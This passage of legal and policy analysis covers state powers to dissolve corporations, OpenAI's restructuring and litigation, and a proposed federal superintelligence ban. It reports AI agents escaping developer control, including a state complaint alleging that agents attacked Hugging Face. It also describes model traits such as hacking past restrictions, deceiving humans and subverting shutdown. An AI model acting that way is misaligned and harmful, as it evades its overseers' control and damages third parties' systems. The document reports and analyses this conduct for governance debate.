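The same year, New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, sought to dissolve two non-profits that the cigarette industry had set up. The Tobacco Institute lobbied and ran publicity for the industry, and the Council for Tobacco Research paid for scientific studies. Vacco argued that they had used their non-profit status to mislead the public about the dangers of smoking. The Council agreed to close that autumn, and the national settlement between the states and the largest cigarette makers in November 1998 required both organisations to dissolve. Philip Morris and the other companies that had funded them continued to sell cigarettes.

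New York also ended the Donald J. Trump Foundation, a small charity. Attorney General Barbara Underwood sued in June 2018, alleging that Trump had used its money to settle disputes involving his businesses and had let his presidential campaign direct its gifts. The foundation agreed in December to dissolve under court supervision. A judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million in damages, and the foundation's remaining money, about $1.8 million, went to other charities.

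In August 2020, New York Attorney General Letitia James sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a non-profit with millions of members that was chartered in New York in 1871. She alleged that its leaders had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit, and she asked the court to dissolve it. The NRA fought the suit, and on March 2, 2022, Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims before trial. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022), he held that even if James proved the corruption, it would not be the kind of public harm that justifies a "corporate death penalty".

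In the decision, as published by FindLaw, Cohen wrote that dissolution "should be the last option, not the first". He reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the leaders had stolen from the NRA and its donors, so the NRA was as much a victim as an offender. According to Nonprofit Issues' *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association*, he faulted James for failing to distinguish the organisation from its leaders, and noted that some members had tried to reform it. James had not alleged that the misconduct enriched the NRA, or that the NRA existed mainly to carry it out. He also reasoned that dissolution might burden the members' rights of speech and assembly.

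Cohen let most of James's other claims continue. In 2024 a jury found that the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had cost the NRA $5.4 million. Cohen barred him from working for it in a financial role for ten years, so James had removed the person she blamed and the members still had their organisation.

In September 2023, in the case against the Trump Organization, Justice Arthur Engoron found that Trump and his companies had used false financial statements to deceive banks and insurers. According to the New York State Bar Association (2025), he cancelled the companies' certificates under section 130 of the General Business Law and told the parties to suggest receivers "to manage the dissolution". But section 130 covers the names businesses operate under, so cancelling a certificate would not ordinarily end a company's legal existence. Lawyers disagreed about what the order meant.

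The cancellation never took effect. An appeals court suspended it within weeks, and in February 2024 Engoron withdrew it because he thought an outside monitor and a compliance director would be enough. He left open the possibility of dissolving particular companies later. He also ordered the defendants to pay a sum that grew with interest to about half a billion dollars.

On August 21, 2025, all five appeals judges agreed to throw out that payment, but they split three ways on the underlying case. Two thought Engoron had rightly found fraud and two wanted a new trial, according to *Appeals court throws out Trump's $454 million civil fraud judgment* (Katersky, Charalambous and Portnoy, 2025). The fifth would have dismissed the case (New York Appellate Digest, 2025). The two who wanted a new trial joined the result only so that the parties could appeal to the state's highest court. The court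 kept the restrictions on how the companies do business, which two of the judges called "well crafted" (InvestmentNews, *NY Appeals court tosses $500M civil fraud penalty against Trump*). James then appealed.

Delaware has mostly used its power against companies involved in crime. The website Backpage carried advertisements for prostitution, including of trafficked children. It had already shut down, and its companies had pleaded guilty to crimes, when the state asked a court to cancel the certificates of four of them. The four agreed in June 2019 (Delaware Department of Justice, *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations*, 2019). This was the first use of a 2018 law that extended the attorney general's power to limited liability companies, a simpler business form than a corporation. Federal prosecutors asked for a delay, so the cancellation had to wait until 31 days after the criminal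 cases ended.

Three months later Attorney General Kathy Jennings sued to dissolve 15 more entities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019) lists six that belonged to Paul Manafort and Richard Gates, who had run Trump's 2016 campaign and later pleaded guilty, and two to Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen. Others had links to drug money. Several had not appointed the local agent that Delaware requires, which suggests that nobody would defend them in court.

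### Which companies lose their charters

| Target | Condition at the time | Did it resist to the end? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North River Sugar, 1890 | Had stopped refining | Yes | Dissolved; the trust became a New Jersey corporation |
| Standard Oil of Ohio, 1892 | Large and operating | Yes | Kept its charter but lost one power |
| Whiskey trust, 1895 | In receivership | Yes | Lost its charter; the business continued |
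| Decimo Club, 1928 | Operating | Yes | Lost its charter |
| Unocal, 1998 | Large and operating | No suit to resist | Attorney general refused to sue |
| Tobacco Institute and Council for Tobacco Research, 1998 | Operating, with industry money | No | Dissolved under settlements |
| Trump Foundation, 2018 | Small charity | No | Dissolved by agreement |
| Backpage, 2019 | Closed | No | Agreed to lose its certificates |
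| NRA, 2022 | Large and operating | Yes | Judge refused dissolution |
| Trump Organization, 2023 | Large and operating | Yes | Cancellation never took effect |

States usually succeed in dissolving a corporation when it is a shell, has already closed or agrees to go. In modern times, no American court seems to have dissolved a large, solvent business for wrongdoing over its owners' objections. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a chapter in an online legal casebook, describes dissolution as a rare remedy for crimes that are "severe and continual". In one of its examples, a Tennessee court revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter for repeatedly playing on Sundays, but the state's supreme court restored it because the offence was too minor. An Illinois medical college that sold degrees to anyone who paid $25 did lose its charter, though the judges did not find that it had committed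 a crime. The outcomes seem to differ because selling degrees was the college's whole business, while the baseball club could easily play on other days.

New York still files such cases against very small companies. In one, Justice Cohen, the judge in the NRA case, considered a petition to dissolve Highup Clothing LLC, which had not responded to the state's claims. These petitions keep the legal power in use, but they provide little evidence of how a judge would treat a company with thousands of staff and well-paid lawyers.

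An attorney general has several reasons not to seek dissolution. Fines, court orders and the removal of managers can usually stop the misconduct with less harm to employees, customers and lenders who did nothing wrong. Delaware also gets a large part of its budget from incorporation, and a company that fears its attorney general may be able to move its charter to another state, as Tesla moved to Texas in 2024. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, a spokesperson for Jennings said that intervention over a company's charter "does not happen often" and usually involves non-profit hospitals.

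Even though dissolution is rare, the threat of it may lead a company to agree to reforms, and no published judgment would record that. But the threat is probably not very frightening when no state has carried it out against a comparable company.

### Public-interest dissolution in Britain and Germany

British ministers can get a court to wind up a company without proving that it broke the law. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, the Secretary of State can apply for a winding-up if official investigations suggest that it would be "expedient in the public interest". The court must then decide for itself whether winding up is "just and equitable". It can appoint a provisional liquidator to take control of the company before the full hearing, which is much more than Marvel would allow in Delaware.

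The government uses this power regularly, mostly against investment scams and other businesses that mislead the public. Its best-known attempt against a large operating company failed. In 2007 it petitioned to wind up the British arm of Amway, which sells household products through a network of individual sellers, because most sellers earned very little and promotional material had exaggerated what they could make. Amway changed its business and promised the court to keep to the changes. The judge refused to wind it up, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2009. An AI developer could try the same defence, but its promises would be less reassuring if it were in court for breaking earlier ones.

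Germany's law is narrower. Section 396 of the Stock Corporation Act applies when a company's managers endanger the common good by breaking the law, and the supervisory board and shareholders fail to dismiss them. The highest authority of the German state where the company is based can then ask a court to dissolve it. This addresses Cohen's concern in the NRA case, because a company can avoid dissolution by removing the managers responsible, and a company that keeps them has a weak claim to be their victim.

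German authorities have hardly ever used the law. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted about 11 million vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests. It paid enormous fines, but Lower Saxony, the state that could have asked a court to dissolve it, did not. Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes. Volkswagen's managers also changed, so the legal test might not have applied.

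### A developer that ignores its own safety commitments

Suppose a Delaware public benefit corporation publishes a safety framework in which it promises not to release any model above a certain level of danger until outsiders have tested the safeguards. Over the next year it releases three such models without the tests. Nobody is badly hurt, but Delaware's attorney general sues under section 284.

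The broken promises would probably not be enough to dissolve the company. Its charter allows any lawful business, and a voluntary policy is not a statute. Three releases might count as a sustained course of conduct, but the attorney general would also have to show fraud, immorality or lawbreaking. To call the releases immoral, the judge would have to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, the sort of judgment Marvel thought courts avoid. The company could also avoid breaking any promise by weakening its framework before each release.

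California's SB 53 strengthens the attorney general's case because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If the company is subject to that law, each release also violates a statute. Delaware can consider offences against other governments, as it did with Backpage's guilty pleas. But Backpage's companies had admitted to serious crimes, while the most that California can seek here is $3 million in civil penalties. The company's lawyers would cite the Nashville baseball club case and argue that a legislature that chose a modest fine did not expect the offender to lose its charter.

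The case would be much stronger if the company had lied. If it told customers, investors and regulators three times that outsiders had tested the safeguards, and its managers knew this was false, the attorney general could argue that the company had engaged in sustained fraud. She could also cite the Decimo Club decision to argue that a company chartered to develop AI responsibly was a sham. That argument is weaker, because the club had gained tax and legal advantages meant for non-profits, while a public benefit corporation is openly a business whose directors may weigh profit against safety.

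She could act before a disaster, since Finch's test covers conduct that threatens the public, but she would still need to persuade the judge that the threat was serious. A documented near miss, such as a model that escaped during an untested release, would help her more than any general argument about superintelligence.

The company could not fully rely on the NRA decision, which does not bind Delaware courts in any case. The NRA's leaders had allegedly enriched themselves at its expense, whereas a developer that skips safety tests benefits by getting its products to market sooner. But millions of people would be using the company's models for ordinary purposes, and the judge would ask why an order to carry out the tests was not enough.

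A court might therefore look for something between dissolution and a fine. In *State v. Missouri Athletic Club* (1914), the Missouri Supreme Court entered judgments of forfeiture against two clubs but suspended the judgments on conditions. A similar order could let the developer keep its charter as long as it allowed outside testing before every release. California's statute expressly permits partial relief. Delaware's section 284 does not mention it, so the parties there might have to agree to such an arrangement.

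A long case would favour the company, because it could keep releasing models. James waited 19 months for a ruling that she could not seek the NRA's dissolution. In that time, a developer with three releases a year would put out four or five more models. The attorney general could ask the court to suspend all the company's activities until the trial, but Marvel refused such an order even against a group that had encouraged people to break the law. The attorney general would have a better chance of getting an order that blocked only the next untested release, and she might not need section 284 to get it.

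## The attempts to have OpenAI dissolved or restructured

A developer that merely ignored its own safety policy would probably keep its Delaware charter, but OpenAI has been easier to challenge because it began as a charity. Since 2024, a consumer group has asked two attorneys general to dissolve OpenAI's non-profit, a coalition of charities has asked for the non-profit's assets to go elsewhere, and Elon Musk has sued over OpenAI's shift toward profit. None of them got what they asked for, but the attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon its first restructuring plan and accept conditions on its second.

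### Why a charity is easier to challenge

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-profit, with a certificate that made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes. Altman explained at the time that the "misaligned incentives" in a profit-making company "would be suboptimal to the world as a whole".

Unlike an ordinary business, a charity has no owners who can change its purpose and keep what it earns. Its donors have given their money away, and the people it is supposed to help usually can't sue, so the law makes the attorney general their representative. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the people OpenAI is supposed to help are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, was therefore the legal representative of people everywhere in this matter,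 although only Delawareans elect her.

California also had some authority over OpenAI, which has its headquarters there, because the state supervises charities from other states that hold assets in California. It could go to court to protect those assets, but only Delaware could revoke OpenAI's charter.

In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and research into a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above investors' caps belonged to the non-profit. By the end of 2023 the non-profit had reported only about $18.5 million of its own but controlled a business valued at $86 billion. Most of the later dispute was about who should have that control and how much it was worth.

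### Public Citizen's request for dissolution

Seven weeks after staff and investors forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back, Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urging him to find out whether the non-profit still controlled the business or had come under its control. Public Citizen argued that if the business was in control, the non-profit no longer served its purpose and Bonta should dissolve it.

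Public Citizen's letter relied on sections 6510 and 6511 of California's Corporations Code. Under section 6510, the grounds for dissolving a charity include failure to carry out its purposes and persistent, pervasive mismanagement. Public Citizen's evidence came mostly from Altman's return, which it blamed on people with a financial interest in the business. It also pointed out that Microsoft, the main investor, had then received a non-voting observer seat on the board. It acknowledged that OpenAI's new arrangements were not completely clear.

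That evidence is suggestive, but a judge might have wanted more than the events of one week before concluding that a charity had failed in its purpose. Also, the two sections apply to corporations formed in California, so Bonta probably could not have used them to dissolve a Delaware non-profit. Public Citizen sent him three more letters in 2024, and in December it wrote to both him and Jennings.

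Dissolving OpenAI's non-profit would not have shut down ChatGPT. When a charity dissolves, its assets must go to another charity with similar purposes, and this charity's main asset was control of the business. Public Citizen wanted the investors to pay for that control and the money to go to new foundations for AI ethics and safety. Similarly, in the 1990s, California made Blue Cross of California, a non-profit health insurer, give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations when it moved its assets into a for-profit company. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, valued control of OpenAI at $30 billion or more in October 2024.

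This remedy would have raised a lot of money for safety work, but it would also have moved control of the business from the charity to investors. Public Citizen thought little would be lost, because it believed the charity had already stopped restraining the business.

### The plan that OpenAI abandoned

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October and hired her own financial adviser. In December the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the charity. Meta, a rival of OpenAI, urged Bonta to stop the conversion.

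On April 9, 2025, a coalition of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wanted him to halt OpenAI's restructuring, establish the full value of its non-profit's assets, and transfer them to one or more independent non-profits. The transfer would have left OpenAI's non-profit with almost nothing, although the coalition did not ask for dissolution.

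The coalition accepted that the 2019 arrangement was technically lawful because the charity's board kept control of the new company, but argued that the events of November 2023 had shown this control to be worthless in practice. It also objected that OpenAI had removed from its stated purpose a commitment to open-source its technology, after donors had given money under the old wording. The coalition calculated that Microsoft and other investors had such large claims on future profits that the charity would receive nothing for years and then at most 2%.

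OpenAI changed its plan on May 5, less than four weeks after the petition. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the non-profit would keep control of it. Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told Bonta that the coalition was attacking a restructuring OpenAI no longer intended. They also denied that the non-profit had lost anything in 2019. They said it had exchanged its assets for a stake in the new company at a fair price, based on an independent valuation, and still held that stake. They added that a charity may own a business, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

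This answer dealt well with the price but was less convincing on control, because the coalition had complained that the board was legally entitled to remove Altman and still failed to do so. OpenAI replied that employees had sincerely supported Altman and that it had since added five independent directors. Neither point shows that a board could remove a popular chief executive in future.

OpenAI attributed the change of plan to its discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and Jennings's office says the change followed "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Former employees and Nobel laureates had also objected, so the officials may not deserve all the credit. But they had an unusually strong bargaining position. OpenAI told Bonta that many investors had refused to put in money under the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional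 on a prompt change, so a long lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if the states eventually lost.

Rose Chan Loui, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA, welcomed the reversal in Rob Wiblin's podcast interview *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025). But she asked about OpenAI's promise, "what's going to back that up?"

### The terms of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware announced that they would not oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. California's conditions are set out in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's are very similar.

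The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the directors of the business and can remove them. This right comes with a special class of shares and does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. The Foundation's board may give those shares up. The states have no say in who sits on that board, but within a year at least two of its members had to be people who were not also directors of the business.

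On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the usual one for public benefit corporations. The Foundation also keeps the safety and security committee, which can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

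OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not give him a veto, but it gives him time to examine the plan, with experts whom the Foundation pays for, and to go to court if he objects. Senior managers must also meet his staff every quarter and provide timely information about the company's operations. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

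The contract sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could presumably ask a judge to make OpenAI keep a promise. He also reserved all his rights and made his decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having disclosed everything material. If it hid something important, he could try to challenge the restructuring itself. Jennings keeps her ordinary powers over charities, including the power to sue to revoke the Foundation's charter. But both officials had more power before the deal closed. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round, according to Tom's Hardware, and a judge would be reluctant to undo a structure that investors had relied on when committing that much money.

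Some of the terms are also weaker than announced. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced a commitment that OpenAI would remain in California, but the signed version is subject to the directors' view of their duties and of what advances the mission.

### Who received what

The Foundation received about 26% of the business and Microsoft 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. That left about 47% for employees and other investors. OpenAI was then valued at roughly $500 billion, so the Foundation's share was worth about $130 billion, more than four times Weissman's minimum estimate a year earlier.

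In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps. The return on a $10 million investment in the first round, for example, was previously capped at $1 billion and now has no limit. The exchange probably favours the Foundation if OpenAI becomes a very large but otherwise ordinary company, but it favours the investors if AI produces the extraordinary wealth the caps were designed for.

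Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written in September 2025 when OpenAI was offering a stake worth $100 billion, objected that even this sum might be too small. Its larger objection was that the stake would go to a foundation run by OpenAI's own directors, which Public Citizen thought would work as the company's charitable arm. Public Citizen again asked for dissolution. After the deal, critics told CalMatters that the terms had many gaps (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

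### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had misused $38 million he gave to support research for humanity's benefit. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, and *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts his claim at $150 billion. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (*Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). California had refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, so he had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

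The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit was three years, and Musk had sued four years after his last contribution. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its trust failed along with the main one.

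The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. As Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought that would be difficult because the deadline for suing was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. California's attorney general has longer to sue, with ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so Musk's defeat does not prevent the state from raising the same complaint.

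### Enforcement in 2026

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, uses evidence from the trial to describe OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the October deal, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The week after the verdict, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). If it had, he might have grounds to reopen his decision not to object. The coalition also asked for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of OpenAI's compliance, according to the Economic Security Project.

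OpenAI has met the clearest deadline. In September 2026, about six weeks before the one-year deadline, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board but not to the board of the business. However, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so when the Foundation reviews what the business has done, most of its directors are reviewing their own decisions.

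Neither attorney general is known to have sued for a breach of the October terms. Bonta has come closest. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and sued both the Foundation and the business on November 16. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

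In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He has not asked for dissolution. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

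If the complaint is accurate, the October terms achieved little in this case. The safety committee's express power to halt releases did not help much against models that escaped during testing. OpenAI had also promised the state timely information, but Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

The November suit also matters for companies that were never charities, because Bonta brought it under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. If he wins, California could use the same laws against another developer whose models break into strangers' computers. Anthropic and Google were businesses from the start, so no attorney general represents humanity as the beneficiary of either, and neither needed a state's consent to restructure a charity. A future founder who has watched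 OpenAI's troubles may well avoid starting as a non-profit, but the company would still be subject to these laws.

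## The bill to charter AI companies and dissolve violators

Rob Bonta's suit could force OpenAI to change its practices, but OpenAI would survive losing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a federal law that could put a developer out of business for violations. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and it reached the Senate on September 23 as bill 5493. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI below that level. Companies could resume that work only with a charter from a new federal department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar also threaten companies with the "corporate death penalty".

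### Two definitions of superintelligence

The bill would make a system illegal if it met either of two definitions, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

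The performance test seems to have become narrower between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary would have banned systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released Astra the day they announced this, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that roughly equals human ability, so a ban on matching people might have covered a model already on sale. The bill's ban on systems that beat people at most tasks would allow more models, but its reach depends largely on which people are used for comparison, because a model can beat the average adult at law, medicine and programming long before it beats the best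 specialists.

The test about disempowering humanity is harder to apply because nobody can safely check whether a system would succeed. A prosecutor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the model hacks computers or deceives the people testing it.

### The precursor traits

The bill treats some of that indirect evidence as a reason for a ban in itself. It forbids any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason counts six listed traits. Together with Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it identifies these among them:

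- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the prohibited traits. Using a system only inside the company would count as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the law by keeping its best model to itself. The ban on possession would also affect people who have never trained a model. For example, a university that had downloaded a Chinese model that is good at hacking would possess an illegal system.

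Developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after much of the training is done. A laboratory that discovered a dangerous trait would therefore already possess a forbidden system. Sanders and Casar apparently expect some such models to exist for a while, because their summary has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. A law with 20-year sentences should state that a developer which reports such a discovery and promptly repairs or deletes the model has committed no crime. Otherwise executives could lower their legal risk by testing less.

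### The pause, the department and the charter

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, the same threshold as in Sanders's wealth fund bill. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", but its developer takes on extra duties and can continue training.

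According to Stan, the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it absorbed existing agencies and the president wanted it. A president hostile to AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted it over could fill the department with friends of the industry and approve weak rules. The second danger seems greater under Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

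The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have cabinet rank and a board of technical advisers. It would monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

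If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the release would go ahead. Unlike approval of single models, chartering would also let officials consider a company's whole record, such as whether it had hidden an earlier accident.

This bill comes closer than any other before Congress to what critics of the companies' authority demand, but its charter would still let American officials accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries, such as a farmer in Zambia.

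### What a "corporate death penalty" could mean

The phrase has no settled legal meaning. In their summary, Sanders and Casar do not explain who would impose the penalty, what the government would have to prove, whether the company would get a hearing or an appeal, or who would receive its property. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on a personal blog, Ganglani (2026) writes that a court could dissolve a company that broke the law, but cites no section of the bill. That is plausible, since American law normally leaves dissolution to judges, but it answers only the question of who would impose the penalty. The summary is also unreliable on the bill's details, as the change in the definition of superintelligence shows.

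The penalty could be losing the federal charter. The company would have to stop building and selling advanced AI, but it would still be a Delaware corporation that could own data centres, collect debts and sue the department. This might be nearly as bad as dissolution for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides build and sell AI, while Google could continue selling advertisements.

The penalty could instead be dissolution. Federal judges can already dissolve a state-chartered company under the racketeering law of 1970, which Congress wrote mainly against organised crime. The law allows "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise" and requires the judge to protect the rights of innocent people. If a company exists mainly to commit crimes, federal sentencing guidelines also direct judges to set a fine large enough to take all its net assets, up to the maximum fine for the offence.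 Both rules depend on proof of other serious offences, but a new AI law could use the same procedure for an offence of its own.

In the summary, the penalty applies to any entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. Read literally, this would let the government seek to dissolve a company for starting to train a harmless translation model during the pause, if the model was large enough to be covered. Congress can set a lower standard than Judge Finch's in the sugar trust case, but a judge with any discretion would probably still look for some harm or threat to the public. The summary mentions no fine for companies, so it offers no milder penalty for small breaches.

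A receiver who sold an illegal model's weights to the highest bidder would defeat the purpose of the law. The department's duty to supervise the destruction of superintelligence suggests that the receiver would not sell them. Computers and buildings, however, would be just as useful to another developer.

Prison may deter some executives more than dissolution would. Limited liability caps what shareholders lose in a dissolution, just as it does after a catastrophe. An executive who expects to become very rich may be willing to risk investors' money, but he would have to serve a 20-year prison sentence himself.

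### Older plans for federal charters

President Taft asked Congress in 1910 to let large companies incorporate under federal law, partly because states were competing to offer the loosest rules. Congress declined. Senator Elizabeth Warren revived the idea in her Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, and Sanders proposed federal charters for corporations with revenue of at least $100 million during his 2019 presidential campaign. Warren's bill was Senate bill 5493 in the previous Congress, so a search for that number may return the wrong bill.

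Warren's bill would require every American corporation with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. Directors would have to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation take on such a duty by choice. Employees would elect at least 40% of the directors.

Under her bill, a state attorney general could petition the office to revoke a company's charter. The office's director could agree after finding that the company had engaged in repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct, had caused significant harm and had failed to remedy it. The revocation would take effect a year later, giving the company time to persuade Congress to let it keep its charter, perhaps in a modified form.

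A year is too long to wait if a dangerous training run is under way, and a rule that requires repeated misconduct is useless against a disaster that can happen only once. But a law could let officials halt the run the same day and still use something like Warren's procedure to decide whether the company should continue to exist. That would protect the public as quickly as dissolving the company immediately, and a mistaken order would do much less damage.

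A 2026 bill in Rhode Island also treats corporate powers as grants to which the state can attach conditions. States have a good legal basis for this. In the *Dartmouth College* case, Justice Joseph Story suggested that a legislature could reserve the right to change a charter when granting it, and states then wrote such reservations into their laws. Rhode Island's main difficulty is that none of the three leading developers has a Rhode Island charter, and a company that disliked the state's conditions could incorporate elsewhere. A federal charter would be much harder to avoid, because it would still apply if a company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas.

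### Why supporters want a ban

Sanders told reporters that if the companies' own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible damage to that of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. Casar objects to leaving safety to voluntary promises that depend on each company's tolerance for risk, and says that no other industry works this way. He also said that he was excited about AI's potential for medicine and that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

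Some current employees of the leading developers support the bill, including two named in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence.

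Their support carries some weight, because they know the technology and could lose their jobs if the bill passed. But they are a few among thousands of colleagues, and they could be right about the danger without having checked whether this bill defines it well. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares much of their concern, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

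### Traits that today's models already have

Reason's most effective objection quotes the sponsors. When they introduced the bill, they said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw models that people use now. METR's November estimate also supports the objection. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether that "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but, as Reason notes, the bill covers a model that automates research however much time it saves.

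A supporter can reply that this is the reason for the bill, because a law against a dangerous trait is more urgent if companies are already selling models that have it. That reply is consistent, but hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. If every frontier model has at least one forbidden trait, the department could approve none of them, and the charter system would govern only weaker models. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Casar's hopes for medicine, since a model that can do original research in biology may well be able to speed up AI research. The sponsors could fix this by setting a level for each trait, so that the law banned a model that could run a whole AI research programme but allowed one that helped a programmer find mistakes.

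Reason also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which means AI repeatedly designing and building better AI, once without defining it. Ganglani points out that software which automatically tunes a model's settings is already a weak form of it. The missing definition matters less than it seems to because the ban relies on the listed traits, but those are imprecise too. For example, any chatbot that can write a convincing fraudulent email has some capacity to deceive humans.

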